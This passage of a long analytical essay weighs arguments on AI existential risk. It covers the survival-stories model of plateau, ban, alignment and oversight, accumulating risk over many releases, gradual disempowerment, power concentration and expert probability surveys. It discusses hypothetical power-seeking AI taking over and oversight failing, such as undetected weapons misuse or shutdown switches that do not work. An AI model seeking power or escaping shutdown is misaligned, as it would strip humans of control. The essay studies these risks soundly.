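- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals do not lead it to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** some powerful AI would destroy humanity, but people reliably detect it and disable it.

The long horizon makes each of these harder to rely on. A shortage of training data might hold AI back for decades, but is unlikely to do so for millennia. A ban would have to last for thousands of years, even though governments and companies would have strong reasons to break it. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident might lead to a ban, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but they admit that none of their examples has held back a technology for a thousand years. Alignment requires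 only that AI has no interest in destroying people. A superintelligence that flew off to explore space and left everyone alone would meet that requirement, but companies would then go back to work on one they could use.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of the four failure rates, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier safeguards have failed. Cappelen and colleagues calculate this probability for five imaginary people, whose estimates of success appear below.

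| | Plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Ban fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Multiplication magnifies disagreement. The strong optimist thinks each safeguard nine times as likely to work as the pessimist does, and the pessimist ends up with a probability of destruction 6,561 times as high. (Cappelen and colleagues describe this as a gap in the chance of survival, but their chances of survival differ only by a factor of about three.)

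"AI Survival Stories" rejects the strong optimist's figures and puts the risk that AI destroys humanity at 5 per cent or more. Someone who gives a plateau or a ban an 80 per cent chance of saving humanity still needs a 75 per cent chance that alignment or oversight will work if neither does, to bring the risk down to 5 per cent. That would be modest confidence about the next decade, but it is a lot to claim about the next few thousand years.

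### Why oversight might fail in the end

Oversight has to protect people from AI that is already powerful and hostile. Most oversight methods depend on something fallible, which Cappelen and colleagues call a bottleneck. A human supervisor may fail to notice that an AI is misusing a weapons system, or a shutdown switch may not work. These weaknesses matter more over time, because small risks accumulate and AI becomes more capable. To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting 3,000 years, humanity would need an average risk of destruction of no more than about 1 in 28,000 a year.

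Engineers sometimes measure reliability in nines, where 99 per cent is two nines and 99.9 per cent is three. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) argues that developers of systems that pose an existential risk must keep adding nines, because even one failure is unacceptable. The arithmetic supports this advice. If the risk is 10 per cent in the first century and safety gains one nine every century after that, the chance of surviving for ever is about 89 per cent. If safety instead stops improving once it reaches three nines per century, the chance of lasting 1,000 centuries is only about 33 per cent.

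It would also be hard to know that the risk was so low. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg point out in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that an expert who calculates a tiny probability is assuming that the argument behind it is sound. Suppose engineers calculate a risk of one in a million for the coming year, but there is a 1 per cent chance that they have made a mistake and the true risk is 1 per cent. The overall risk is then about one in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake.

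One objection is that AI may improve safety at least as fast as it increases the danger. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the two will not advance in step, so AI will sometimes have a new ability that nobody can yet defend against. If oversight were perfect except for one year in each century, when the risk was 5 per cent, the chance of surviving 3,000 years would be 0.95^30, or about 21 per cent. They also expect researchers to respond to any safe system by building a more powerful one.

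These are good reasons to expect dangerous periods to recur, but not to expect each to be as dangerous as the last. If the first period carried a 5 per cent risk and the risk halved with each one after it, humanity would have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving them all.

### Replies to the four stories

Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, objects in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* that the list of ways to survive may be incomplete. For example, many superhuman AIs with different goals might keep one another in check without human oversight. Overlooking a way to survive would overstate the risk, so Dung treats the method's estimate as an upper bound. He recommends using it alongside Carlsmith's kind of argument, which gives a lower bound because it may overlook ways to die.

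In a response published in December 2025, Cappelen and colleagues accepted this point in principle and agreed to add rival AIs as a fifth story, but they doubted that they had missed much. They compared their method to working out whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The comparison makes the method look more reliable than it is, because we know from experience why people miss parties but have no experience of a civilization living with superintelligence for a thousand years.

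Marco Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows how easily the result moves in either direction. Aligned AI might be the best tool for overseeing other AI, so a failure of alignment would also remove some methods of oversight. Grossi therefore cuts the moderate optimist's chance that oversight works from 50 to 25 per cent, which raises the total risk from 6.25 to about 9.4 per cent. But adding one unknown way to survive, also at 50 per cent, halves the original total to about 3.1 per cent, and adding four cuts it to 0.4 per cent. Grossi concludes that nobody can sensibly put a number on the unknown ways to survive, or therefore on the total. This seems right for these figures, which change with how many unknown ways one chooses to count and not with any evidence about AI.

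Grossi also notes that the safeguards can interfere with each other. An attempted ban might dry up funding for AI research, leaving people less able to control a powerful system if someone built it anyway.

In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc argues that conflict between AI and people need not end in destruction, since most countries do not destroy their rivals even though they have conflicting goals and want power. Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries deter one another because each can seriously harm the others, and people might be unable to seriously harm a superintelligence. They add that over thousands of years countries, too, might well cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. This second reply somewhat weakens the case against AI in particular, because it suggests that much of the danger comes from the length of time.

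### Repeated releases

Small risks could also add up within a few years. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's view that an extinction risk below 2 per cent would not be reason enough to halt AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each model separately. If OpenAI could take a 2 per cent risk with GPT-5, it could presumably do so again with GPT-6 and GPT-7, and its rivals could do the same with their own models. After a few dozen releases, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. If the risks are independent, the chance of survival drops below one half at the 35th release, to 49.3 per cent. To keep the total risk from 35 releases to 2 per cent, developers would have to keep the risk from each below about 0.06 per cent.

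Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, describes a similar problem for cautious regulators. Each new system may add too little risk to justify stopping it, even when the whole series is clearly too dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues reply that regulators should also take into account that each year of development makes the next harder to stop, because society comes to depend on AI.

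But the risks of successive models are probably not independent, since developers reuse many of the same methods. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the usual way of training AI is badly flawed, and that each release carries a 10 per cent risk if it is and no risk otherwise. The first release then has a 2 per cent risk, as in Häggström's example, but the chance of surviving 35 releases is still about 80 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues are right that small risks tend to accumulate unless they are perfectly correlated, but in this example the total risk never exceeds 20 per cent, however many releases follow.

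In this example, each harmless release is also evidence that the training method is sound. Real releases are weaker evidence, because a model too weak to take over the world would be harmless even if its training were badly flawed.

### The time of perils

Many people who think the present risk is high expect it to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that civilizations on many planets discover technologies powerful enough to destroy them, and that some set limits and "safely pass through the time of perils" while others perish. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that we live at the "hinge of history", and that humanity could get through its most dangerous period by acting wisely over the next few centuries.

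The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, but the risk from natural causes such as asteroids at only 1 in 10,000 per century. If people eliminated the dangers they create and only this natural risk remained, humanity would last about a million years on average.

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad works out what this hope requires. In his model, the risk is 20 per cent per century during the perilous period and then drops to a constant low level. The chance of surviving the period is 64 per cent if it lasts two centuries, 11 per cent if it lasts ten and about 1 in 70,000 if it lasts fifty. In his analogy, a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend has every reason to concentrate on staying alive. But a person who faces the same daily risk for a year will almost certainly die whatever she does, and might do better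 to enjoy the time she has.

The length of the perilous period also affects how much good a reduction in risk would do. Suppose this century's risk is cut by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, and the risk after the perilous period is 0.1 per cent per century. By Thorstad's calculation, the cut is worth 16 extra centuries of human life if the perilous period lasts two centuries, but only a tenth of a century if it lasts fifty. Pessimism about later centuries therefore weakens one of the main arguments for reducing this century's risk.

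Thorstad doubts that the risk will drop soon enough or far enough. Pessimists think it is high because new technology is so destructive, but future technology will probably be even more destructive. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad complains that they do not explain how this would happen or why it would reduce the risk so much. Ord mentions unity as one form of wisdom. But a country with a twentieth of the world's population already has a twentieth of the world's reasons to prevent extinction, so joining a world government would strengthen its reasons at most twentyfold, whereas a drop in risk from 20 to 0.01 per cent per century is a 2,000-fold reduction.

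Leopold Aschenbrenner makes an economic argument that societies should spend more on safety as they grow richer, because extra consumption benefits them less and they have more to lose. In his model the risk is proportional to C^ε × H^(−β), where C is consumption, H is the output of the safety sector, and ε and β are constants. If both constants are 1, a society that doubles its consumption and quadruples its safety output halves its risk. Under some conditions the risk falls exponentially, so its sum over time is finite and humanity has a real chance of lasting for billions of years. A comment on the forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suggests that this result depends mainly on safety research cutting the risk exponentially and fast enough.

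Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he objects that the danger from AI comes more from technology than from consumption. Safety research can also create new dangers, since a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. Aschenbrenner also assumes that societies spend the ideal amount on safety, but each country would rather leave the expense to others.

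Sagan also thought that a civilization would have to settle other planets to survive. Settlement would protect people against asteroids, but Thorstad doubts that a superintelligence able to control all life on Earth would be unable to defeat a few colonists on Mars. The distances between stars might give more protection, but only after many millennia. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, criticises Thorstad's treatment of the subject but shares the suspicion that humanity will not last without "a real game-changer".

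Thorstad's objections make it unwise to assume that the risk will fall, but they do not show that it will stay high. The assumption of a constant 20 per cent risk per century over thousands of years also needs an argument.

### AI as a way out

Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI will end the time of perils. In an earlier version of his argument, he claims only that the arguments that do not appeal to AI are too weak (Thorstad 2022). Bostrom has suggested that AI could put civilization under the control of a single authority able to manage existential risks. An aligned superintelligence might, for example, detect an engineered virus before it spread, or stop anyone from building a misaligned rival. Humanity would then need to get alignment right only once, rather than with every new system.

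Aaronson's willingness to accept some risk from AI depends on a hope of this kind. Suppose that humanity faces a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year from other causes, and that building advanced AI adds a one-off 10 per cent risk but cuts the yearly risk to 0.01 per cent. Humanity's chance of surviving a century would be 90 per cent without advanced AI and 89 per cent with it. Over 1,000 years, its chance would be 37 per cent without advanced AI and 81 per cent with it.

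This comparison leaves out the option of building AI later. If fifty years of further research cut the initial risk from 10 to 5 per cent, humanity would have a 90.4 per cent chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, compared with 89.6 per cent over the same period if it built AI at once. The case for going ahead therefore depends on how quickly the other dangers accumulate and how much safer a delay would make AI.

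An authority able to prevent every dangerous project for thousands of years could also be impossible to remove. If it governed badly, people might avoid extinction but live under a permanent worldwide dictatorship, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

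## How humans could lose influence without any AI takeover

The takeover argument depends on an AI that seeks power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could permanently lose control even if no AI tries to take it. People would hand over work and decisions piece by piece, often for sensible reasons, until they could no longer change how society runs. Joy had the same fear in 2000, and Kulveit and colleagues add an account of why institutions would stop serving people.

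### Why institutions serve people

Their argument has six steps. Economies, governments and cultures now serve human interests tolerably well, though nothing guarantees that they will keep doing so. They do so partly because people steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without human work and thought. If AI supplies the work and thought, both influences weaken and the institutions may drift away from what people want. Where institutions already reward harmful results, AI will collect those rewards more efficiently than people did. Problems in one system also spread to others, since companies can use money to shape laws and laws affect who makes money. If all these systems drift away from human interests at once, people may end up unable to influence events or even to feed themselves.

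Every society so far has depended on human work, so the dependence is easy to overlook. A general who orders troops to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse, and a government that lives on income tax has a reason to keep workers healthy. Even the vote may rest on this dependence. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that liberal democracy is a historical "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete with other states. The need for human work has also limited harmful cultural movements. A movement that persuaded its followers to stop working would normally die out or lose to its rivals, but if machines did the work, it could flourish while its members suffered.

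The last step, permanence, is the hardest to establish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. A country that could still dismiss its AI officials and train people to replace them would not have lost control for good.

### A state that lives off AI

Suppose a government spends $1 billion on technical colleges, which raise its citizens' wages by a total of $5 billion. If it taxes wages at 30 per cent, it gets back $1.5 billion and the colleges pay for themselves. Now suppose AI does most jobs and the same colleges raise wages by only $500 million. The government gets back $150 million, while a power station for data centres might earn it a profit. It may still fund the colleges because voters want them, but it no longer needs them for revenue.

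A general strike would also become a weaker threat. It can bring down a government that depends on citizens' taxes, but it would hardly hurt one that gets nearly all its money from a few AI companies. That government would be much more alarmed by a complaint from one of those companies, so it would be tempted to relax any rule that slowed them down. The companies would then earn more, and could spend some of it persuading the public that the change was sensible. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a possible outcome in which people keep their votes and formal authority but real power has moved elsewhere.

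Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that AI able to do virtually all valuable work could erode revenue from taxes on both wages and human consumption. *The future of tax policy* (2026), also by Korinek and Lockwood, concludes that the main burden of taxation will have to shift away from labour. That would let governments keep funding pensions and hospitals. But Kulveit and colleagues note that redistribution only shifts the burden of supporting people from the economy to the state. People who live on government payments depend on the government continuing to care about their interests even when it no longer needs them.

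No rich country is close to this point. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models several scenarios for the European Union, which are not forecasts. In the most severe, private-sector automation rises by 10 percentage points and labour's share of total income falls by about 8 to 10 points, which would still leave workers with a large part of the EU's income. The share has fallen by only 0.1 to 0.2 points a year in recent decades, and at that rate a drop this large would take 40 to 100 years.

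### The comparison with oil

Some governments already get their revenue from something other than their citizens' work. Many studies have found that authoritarian countries with more oil are less likely to become democracies, a pattern that political scientists call the resource curse. Haber and Menaldo (2008) disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* They looked at how each country changed over time, instead of comparing countries, and found that dependence on oil and minerals was not associated with weaker democracy. A comment on *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series that likens AI to oil, objects that Norway and the Congo differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show the effect of resources. Haber and Menaldo's method avoids this problem.

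Andersen and Ross then re-examined Haber and Menaldo's data in *The Big Oil Change*. They accept that there may have been no resource curse before the 1970s, but find a pronounced one since about 1980. Their explanation is that during the 1970s, governments in developing countries captured oil profits that had previously gone to foreign firms.

If they are right, AI should have this effect mainly where the government can tax the companies that own it. Wossnig's *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) finds a similar division. In his model, a country that owns the automation has to deal with inequality at home, while a country that imports it loses tax revenue and gradually loses ownership of its capital. The importing country's government would still need taxes from its citizens, but those citizens would have less money to pay them.

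The research on oil is also mostly about why dictatorships last, which is somewhat reassuring for democracies. Norway was a stable democracy long before it found oil, and it now invests the proceeds in a fund for the public. In a model described by Princeton University, regions with more human and social capital before extraction begins are much more likely to escape the resource curse.

Oil states still need human soldiers and officials. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per head and had each been ruled by one autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers in countries like Oman built welfare states because they feared revolt. A ruler with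 automated police would have less reason to fear revolt.

### Earlier fears about work

The argument depends on AI making human labour unnecessary. People have made that prediction about earlier machines, but jobs survived. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, quotes Charlotte Brontë on textile machines that "threw thousands out of work" and an American labour secretary who asked in 1927 whether machinery simply dispensed with workers. *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that the tax base would erode only if labour's share of income fell dramatically for many years, which is unlikely because displaced workers will find other jobs.

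Wages can rise even if labour's share of income falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in twelve industrialised economies labour's share is above the level at which wages would be highest, so a technology that reduced it would raise wages. But the paper also warns that democracy could become less stable if workers owned little of the capital.

This history is good evidence against expecting mass unemployment soon. It is weaker evidence about AI that can do nearly everything, because workers in the past moved to tasks that machines could not do. People could always find some paid work, but if an AI did a day's work for $2, few employers would pay a person enough to live on.

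### Capital, votes and good advice

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the best-developed objection. It argues that if wages disappear, income will go to the owners of capital, who are people. AI can invest their money for them, and if AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax those wages and give the money to humans. People would also still decide which films and ideas succeeded, as customers.

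The loss of human power is hard to measure. *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) defines a "power shift" S as the share of all income that goes to AI labour and AI-owned capital. Suppose total income is 100, of which 5 is human wages, 65 is the return on human-owned capital and 30 is payment for AI labour. S is then 0.3. But if the 30 goes to the company that owns the AI, and people own that company, humans still receive all 100. S measures a loss of human power only if the AI keeps the money or the AI's owners no longer control how it is spent.

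Ownership does little for people who own almost nothing, though. In the model of *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), capital eventually takes nearly all income, so a person's share of income depends only on how much capital she owns. A tax on capital could pay everyone a basic income, but the payment would have to rise in line with capital income to keep recipients' share from shrinking, and owners would have a reason to lobby against that. Suppose the payments start at 30 per cent of capital income and grow by 5 per cent a year, while capital income grows by 10 per cent. After twenty years recipients can buy more than two and a half times as much, but their share of capital income has fallen below 12 per cent, which makes them much less important to the economy.

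Voting might correct this, especially if everyone had an honest AI adviser. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose power against their will when truthful advisers would warn them in time. It guesses that all humans losing power despite successful alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, and adds that a slow decline would leave time to respond.

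*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* replies that companies and states pursue goals of their own. It illustrates this by assigning 60 per cent of the world's present agency to individuals and 20 per cent each to companies and states. If AI then doubled what individuals can do but multiplied what companies and states can do by ten, individuals' share would fall to 23 per cent, even though each of them had an excellent adviser. People may also prefer bad advice. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* itself imagines customers choosing AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks.

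In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) complains that people in these scenarios are strangely passive. He points out that Kulveit and colleagues model only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the public opposition that has redirected technologies before. He expects serious conflict even before the most advanced AI arrives. His criticism is fair, but strikes and mutinies work because somebody needs the strikers and the soldiers, so opposition is likely to achieve most if it comes early, while those people are still needed.

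Taken together, the objections make it doubtful that every human would lose power if alignment succeeded. They are much less reassuring about most humans.

Humanity would lose the ability to decide its own direction and to change its mind later, but some people would not regret this. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are selfish and often incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. Someone who cares mainly about how well people live may agree, but someone who thinks people should govern themselves, even badly, will not.

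### Permanent rule by a small group

In this second future, a few people keep control of the AI and use it to control everyone else. Dictators have always needed other people to fight and administer for them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that automated armies could make coups easier, and that very fast growth could turn a small economic lead into permanent dominance. Suppose two economies each grow at a rate proportional to the square of their size, and one starts 10 per cent larger. By the time the smaller economy has grown tenfold, the larger one is eleven times the size of the smaller. Under ordinary exponential growth, the lead would have stayed at 10 per cent.

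Such a regime could still hold elections. Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, described to 80,000 Hours a version in which American voters elect whoever offers them the most material benefits, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and shape what people believe. The tools for this are also not limited to dictatorships. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems across political regimes and found that the features that help authoritarian rule, such as centralised data and gaps in oversight, do not correspond neatly to the type of government.

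If a few people took control, some humans would still steer humanity's future, but everyone else would lose their say and any means of removing a bad ruler. The rulers would presumably deny that this was a loss, and so might people who trusted them to govern wisely. A sceptic could add that most people have little power now. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, notes that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But today's dictators grow old and depend on allies who may desert them. If a regime solved both problems, people could no longer even hope for a better successor.

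### A life with nothing left that needs doing

The third future could be rich, free and democratic. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a "solved world" in which technology does everything better than people can. Jobs go first, but many hobbies also lose their point. A pill keeps people fit without exercise, and a robot looks after a child better than its parents do. People would no longer feel needed, and they would lose the kind of purpose that comes from knowing something will go wrong unless they act.

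Bostrom doubts that this would ruin people's lives, because they would still have pleasure, rich experiences, activities worth doing for their own sake and goals they set themselves, as well as traditions and promises that only they could honour. The philosopher John Danaher goes further in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), arguing that paid work is bad for most people and that they should welcome its end. He worries more about machines taking over science and moral decisions, because people would then watch achievements instead of making them. His preferred remedy is a life built largely around games, where the effort matters even though nothing outside the game depends on the result.

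Jacobs's survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, America, Denmark and India suggests that people would respond very differently to life without their jobs. About a quarter of workers valued their jobs mainly for the pay, and 79 per cent of them said they would turn to leisure or travel if their income were guaranteed. A third valued the work for its own sake, and most of them said they would volunteer or care for others. A fifth of all workers said they would keep their jobs even if offered 120 per cent of their salary to leave. But respondents were imagining life without their own jobs in a world where volunteers were still useful.

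## What experts estimate, and how much the estimates are worth

A hostile AI could take control of humanity's future, or humanity could slowly hand everything over to AI, and an estimate of the total danger has to cover both. People who follow AI call such an estimate P(doom), one person's judgement of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith worked his out from six premises, and Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne theirs from four survival stories. Most of the figures newspapers quote come from simply asking people for their estimates.

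### The 5 per cent figure

The best-known estimate comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent.

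The two figures differ because a few people gave very high answers. Suppose nine researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 15, 40 and 72 per cent. The median, or middle answer, is 5 per cent, but the mean is 16.2 per cent, and the last two answers make up more than three quarters of the total. A journalist could truthfully write that four in nine put the risk at 10 per cent or more. The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks. The mean is more useful to someone who considers each of the nine equally likely to be right, because it gives the pessimists' high figures full weight.

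The estimates also vary with the wording of the question. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, other respondents received one of two variants at random. One variant added "within the next 100 years". Its median was again 5 per cent, and its mean was 14.4 per cent according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The other variant covered only catastrophes that result from human inability to control AI, and its median was 10 per cent. Taken together, these answers are incoherent, because losing control of AI is only one way it could cause a catastrophe and so cannot be more probable than all the ways combined. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to picture.

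According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, newspaper headlines reported the result as a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity, although the question also covered disempowerment. AI Impacts concedes that it does not know how much of the 5 per cent is for literal extinction, and that the share may be low.

A 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, which AI Impacts also discusses, found a much larger effect of wording. They showed people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of nearly a million, enough to turn 5 per cent into about 1 in 20 million. AI Impacts replies that nobody else seems to have found this effect, and that someone who means one in a million but wants to give a whole-number percentage would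 write 0 or 1, not 5. This reply is reasonable for researchers who use probabilities at work, but less reassuring about polls of the general public.

### Superforecasters and newer panels

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which domain experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting political and economic events, forecast existential and catastrophic risks. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that 89 experts and 80 superforecasters took part over four months, in four stages. In the results, published in 2023, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster at about 0.4 per cent.

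The largest recent panel gave higher probabilities for a much milder event. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in three anonymous rounds in late 2025. They could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if developers and governments carried on as usual. They gave dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, a 21.5 per cent chance. But a catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, and Hurricane Katrina alone cost more than $100 billion on Carlsmith's figures. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced probabilities of only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent for the same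 date.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a survey from November 2026 that asked 241 models from 33 developers the question used in the 2023 survey. The models learned from human writing, which includes many estimates of this risk, so their agreement on a figure in the human range adds little independent evidence.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports another recent survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development. This does not show how high they put P(doom), because someone who estimates the risk at 3 per cent may well consider that unacceptably high.

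### Estimates from inside the companies

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported a colleague who had just resigned in protest. He wrote that people at the company earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that this was his own estimate, not a company forecast.

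Paul Christiano (2026) published his estimates in the same week, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. A steady 4 per cent a year would total 11.5 per cent over three years, so he evidently expects the second and third years to be more dangerous than the first. His figures look more alarming than Hubinger's because they cover a much shorter period, but they are for a different outcome. Christiano wrote that most people "could die" if they lost control of a superintelligence, which leaves open that they would not.

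By mid-November he had raised his estimate from 4 to about 10 per cent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him as saying that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and reports that hundreds of new mathematical results from AI had helped to change his view. This rise in ten weeks shows that he responds to evidence, but it also supports his September warning that the figures were not stable and did not come from a model.

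Other well-known statements are even harder to compare. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei and Yoshua Bengio, and MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton twice. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports the view of Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind research scientist.

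| Person | Outcome | Period given | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Something goes "catastrophically wrong" for civilization | None | 10–25% |
| Bengio (2023) | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None | 20% |
| Hinton | AI wipes out humanity | 20 years | 10% |
| Hinton (April 2024) | "The existential threat" | None | Over 50% |
| Nanda | Human extinction | None | At least 10% |

Hinton's two figures need not contradict each other, because they cover different periods and outcomes. Some people also report their own first judgement, while others adjust it to allow for colleagues who disagree. Christiano calls his September numbers "all-things-considered", but few others say which kind they are giving. These differences cannot explain the whole spread, though. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates from below 0.01 per cent, for Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, for the computer scientist Roman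 Yampolskiy.

### What a probability of extinction means

Nobody can check estimates of the chance of human extinction against a record of outcomes, as they can with weather forecasts. To check a forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on many days, anyone can count whether it rained on about 70 per cent of them. Hubinger's figure is a degree of belief. It means roughly that he considers extinction within ten years more likely than drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten.

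Such a belief can be reasonable or unreasonable, but events will hardly test it. Suppose one person puts the risk for the decade at 10 per cent and another at 1 per cent, so that they give survival probabilities of 90 and 99 per cent. Survival would then favour the lower risk estimate by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1, and if humanity does not survive, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts.

Sceptics object that there is no reference class, meaning no set of similar past cases from which to calculate a frequency. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from the records of thousands of houses, but no known civilization has built a superintelligence. AI could be classed as a new technology, almost none of which have threatened to kill everyone, or as a more capable rival species, which have often harmed the species they displaced. People disagree about which comparison to use, and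 the choice largely determines the estimate.

AI Impacts accepts that the survey answers are rough guesses but defends collecting them. The survey showed that some people who work in AI worry about extinction, which people used to deny. Governments also have to act on some view of the future, whether or not they put numbers on it. These are good reasons to take the worry seriously, but they don't justify trusting the difference between an estimate of 5 per cent and one of 15 per cent.

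### Who chooses to answer

About 85 per cent of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted did not take part, and those who were worried may have been more likely to reply. Self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience that answered a slightly adapted version of the same question before the event began. The mean answer was 50.5 per cent, though the changes to the question and more than two years of further AI progress may also have affected the result.

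The 2023 survey was better protected against over-representing pessimists. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95 per cent of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent. Committed pessimists are therefore unlikely to have produced the result. We don't know what the 85 per cent who did not respond would have said, but AI Impacts found one bias that would have lowered the estimates, because researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia replied less often than average and gave higher estimates.

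Nobody has surveyed a random sample of company insiders. People who think the danger is trivial are unlikely to specialise in alignment, and those who think catastrophe is nearly certain may refuse to work for a frontier developer. Hubinger and Nanda show that serious people close to the technology hold such views, but not how common those views are among their colleagues.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

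In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball objects to how the public discusses these figures. Ball argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose creations no one else can understand, which leads journalists to assume that the people who make the technology must know its dangers best. When Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the interviewer could only express shock. Ball thinks the right response is to challenge the framing rather than argue about the percentage.

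Some critics call the warnings a publicity stunt. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that this was "demonstrably false", because the concerns go back decades and he had worked in the field since before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. In the same remarks, reproduced on openparliament.ca, he conceded that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, but he thinks they are mostly scared of what they are building and want someone to step in and stop the race.

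The history supports Krueger. Wiener and Good wrote about the danger around 1960, and *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of experts on the risks of superintelligence conducted in 2012 and 2013, before OpenAI was founded in 2015. Ball himself points out that the recent claims are not new. A company can still exploit an old and sincere worry, and talk of godlike machines may well impress investors. But that seems a poor explanation of Hubinger's statement, in which he admitted that his employer had no plan for the central problem. The colleague who resigned said, in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that executives tone down their fears for the press.

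Ball's complaint about expertise survives all this. Sincerity does not make people good forecasters, and neither does skill at building neural networks.

### Whose forecasts have been right

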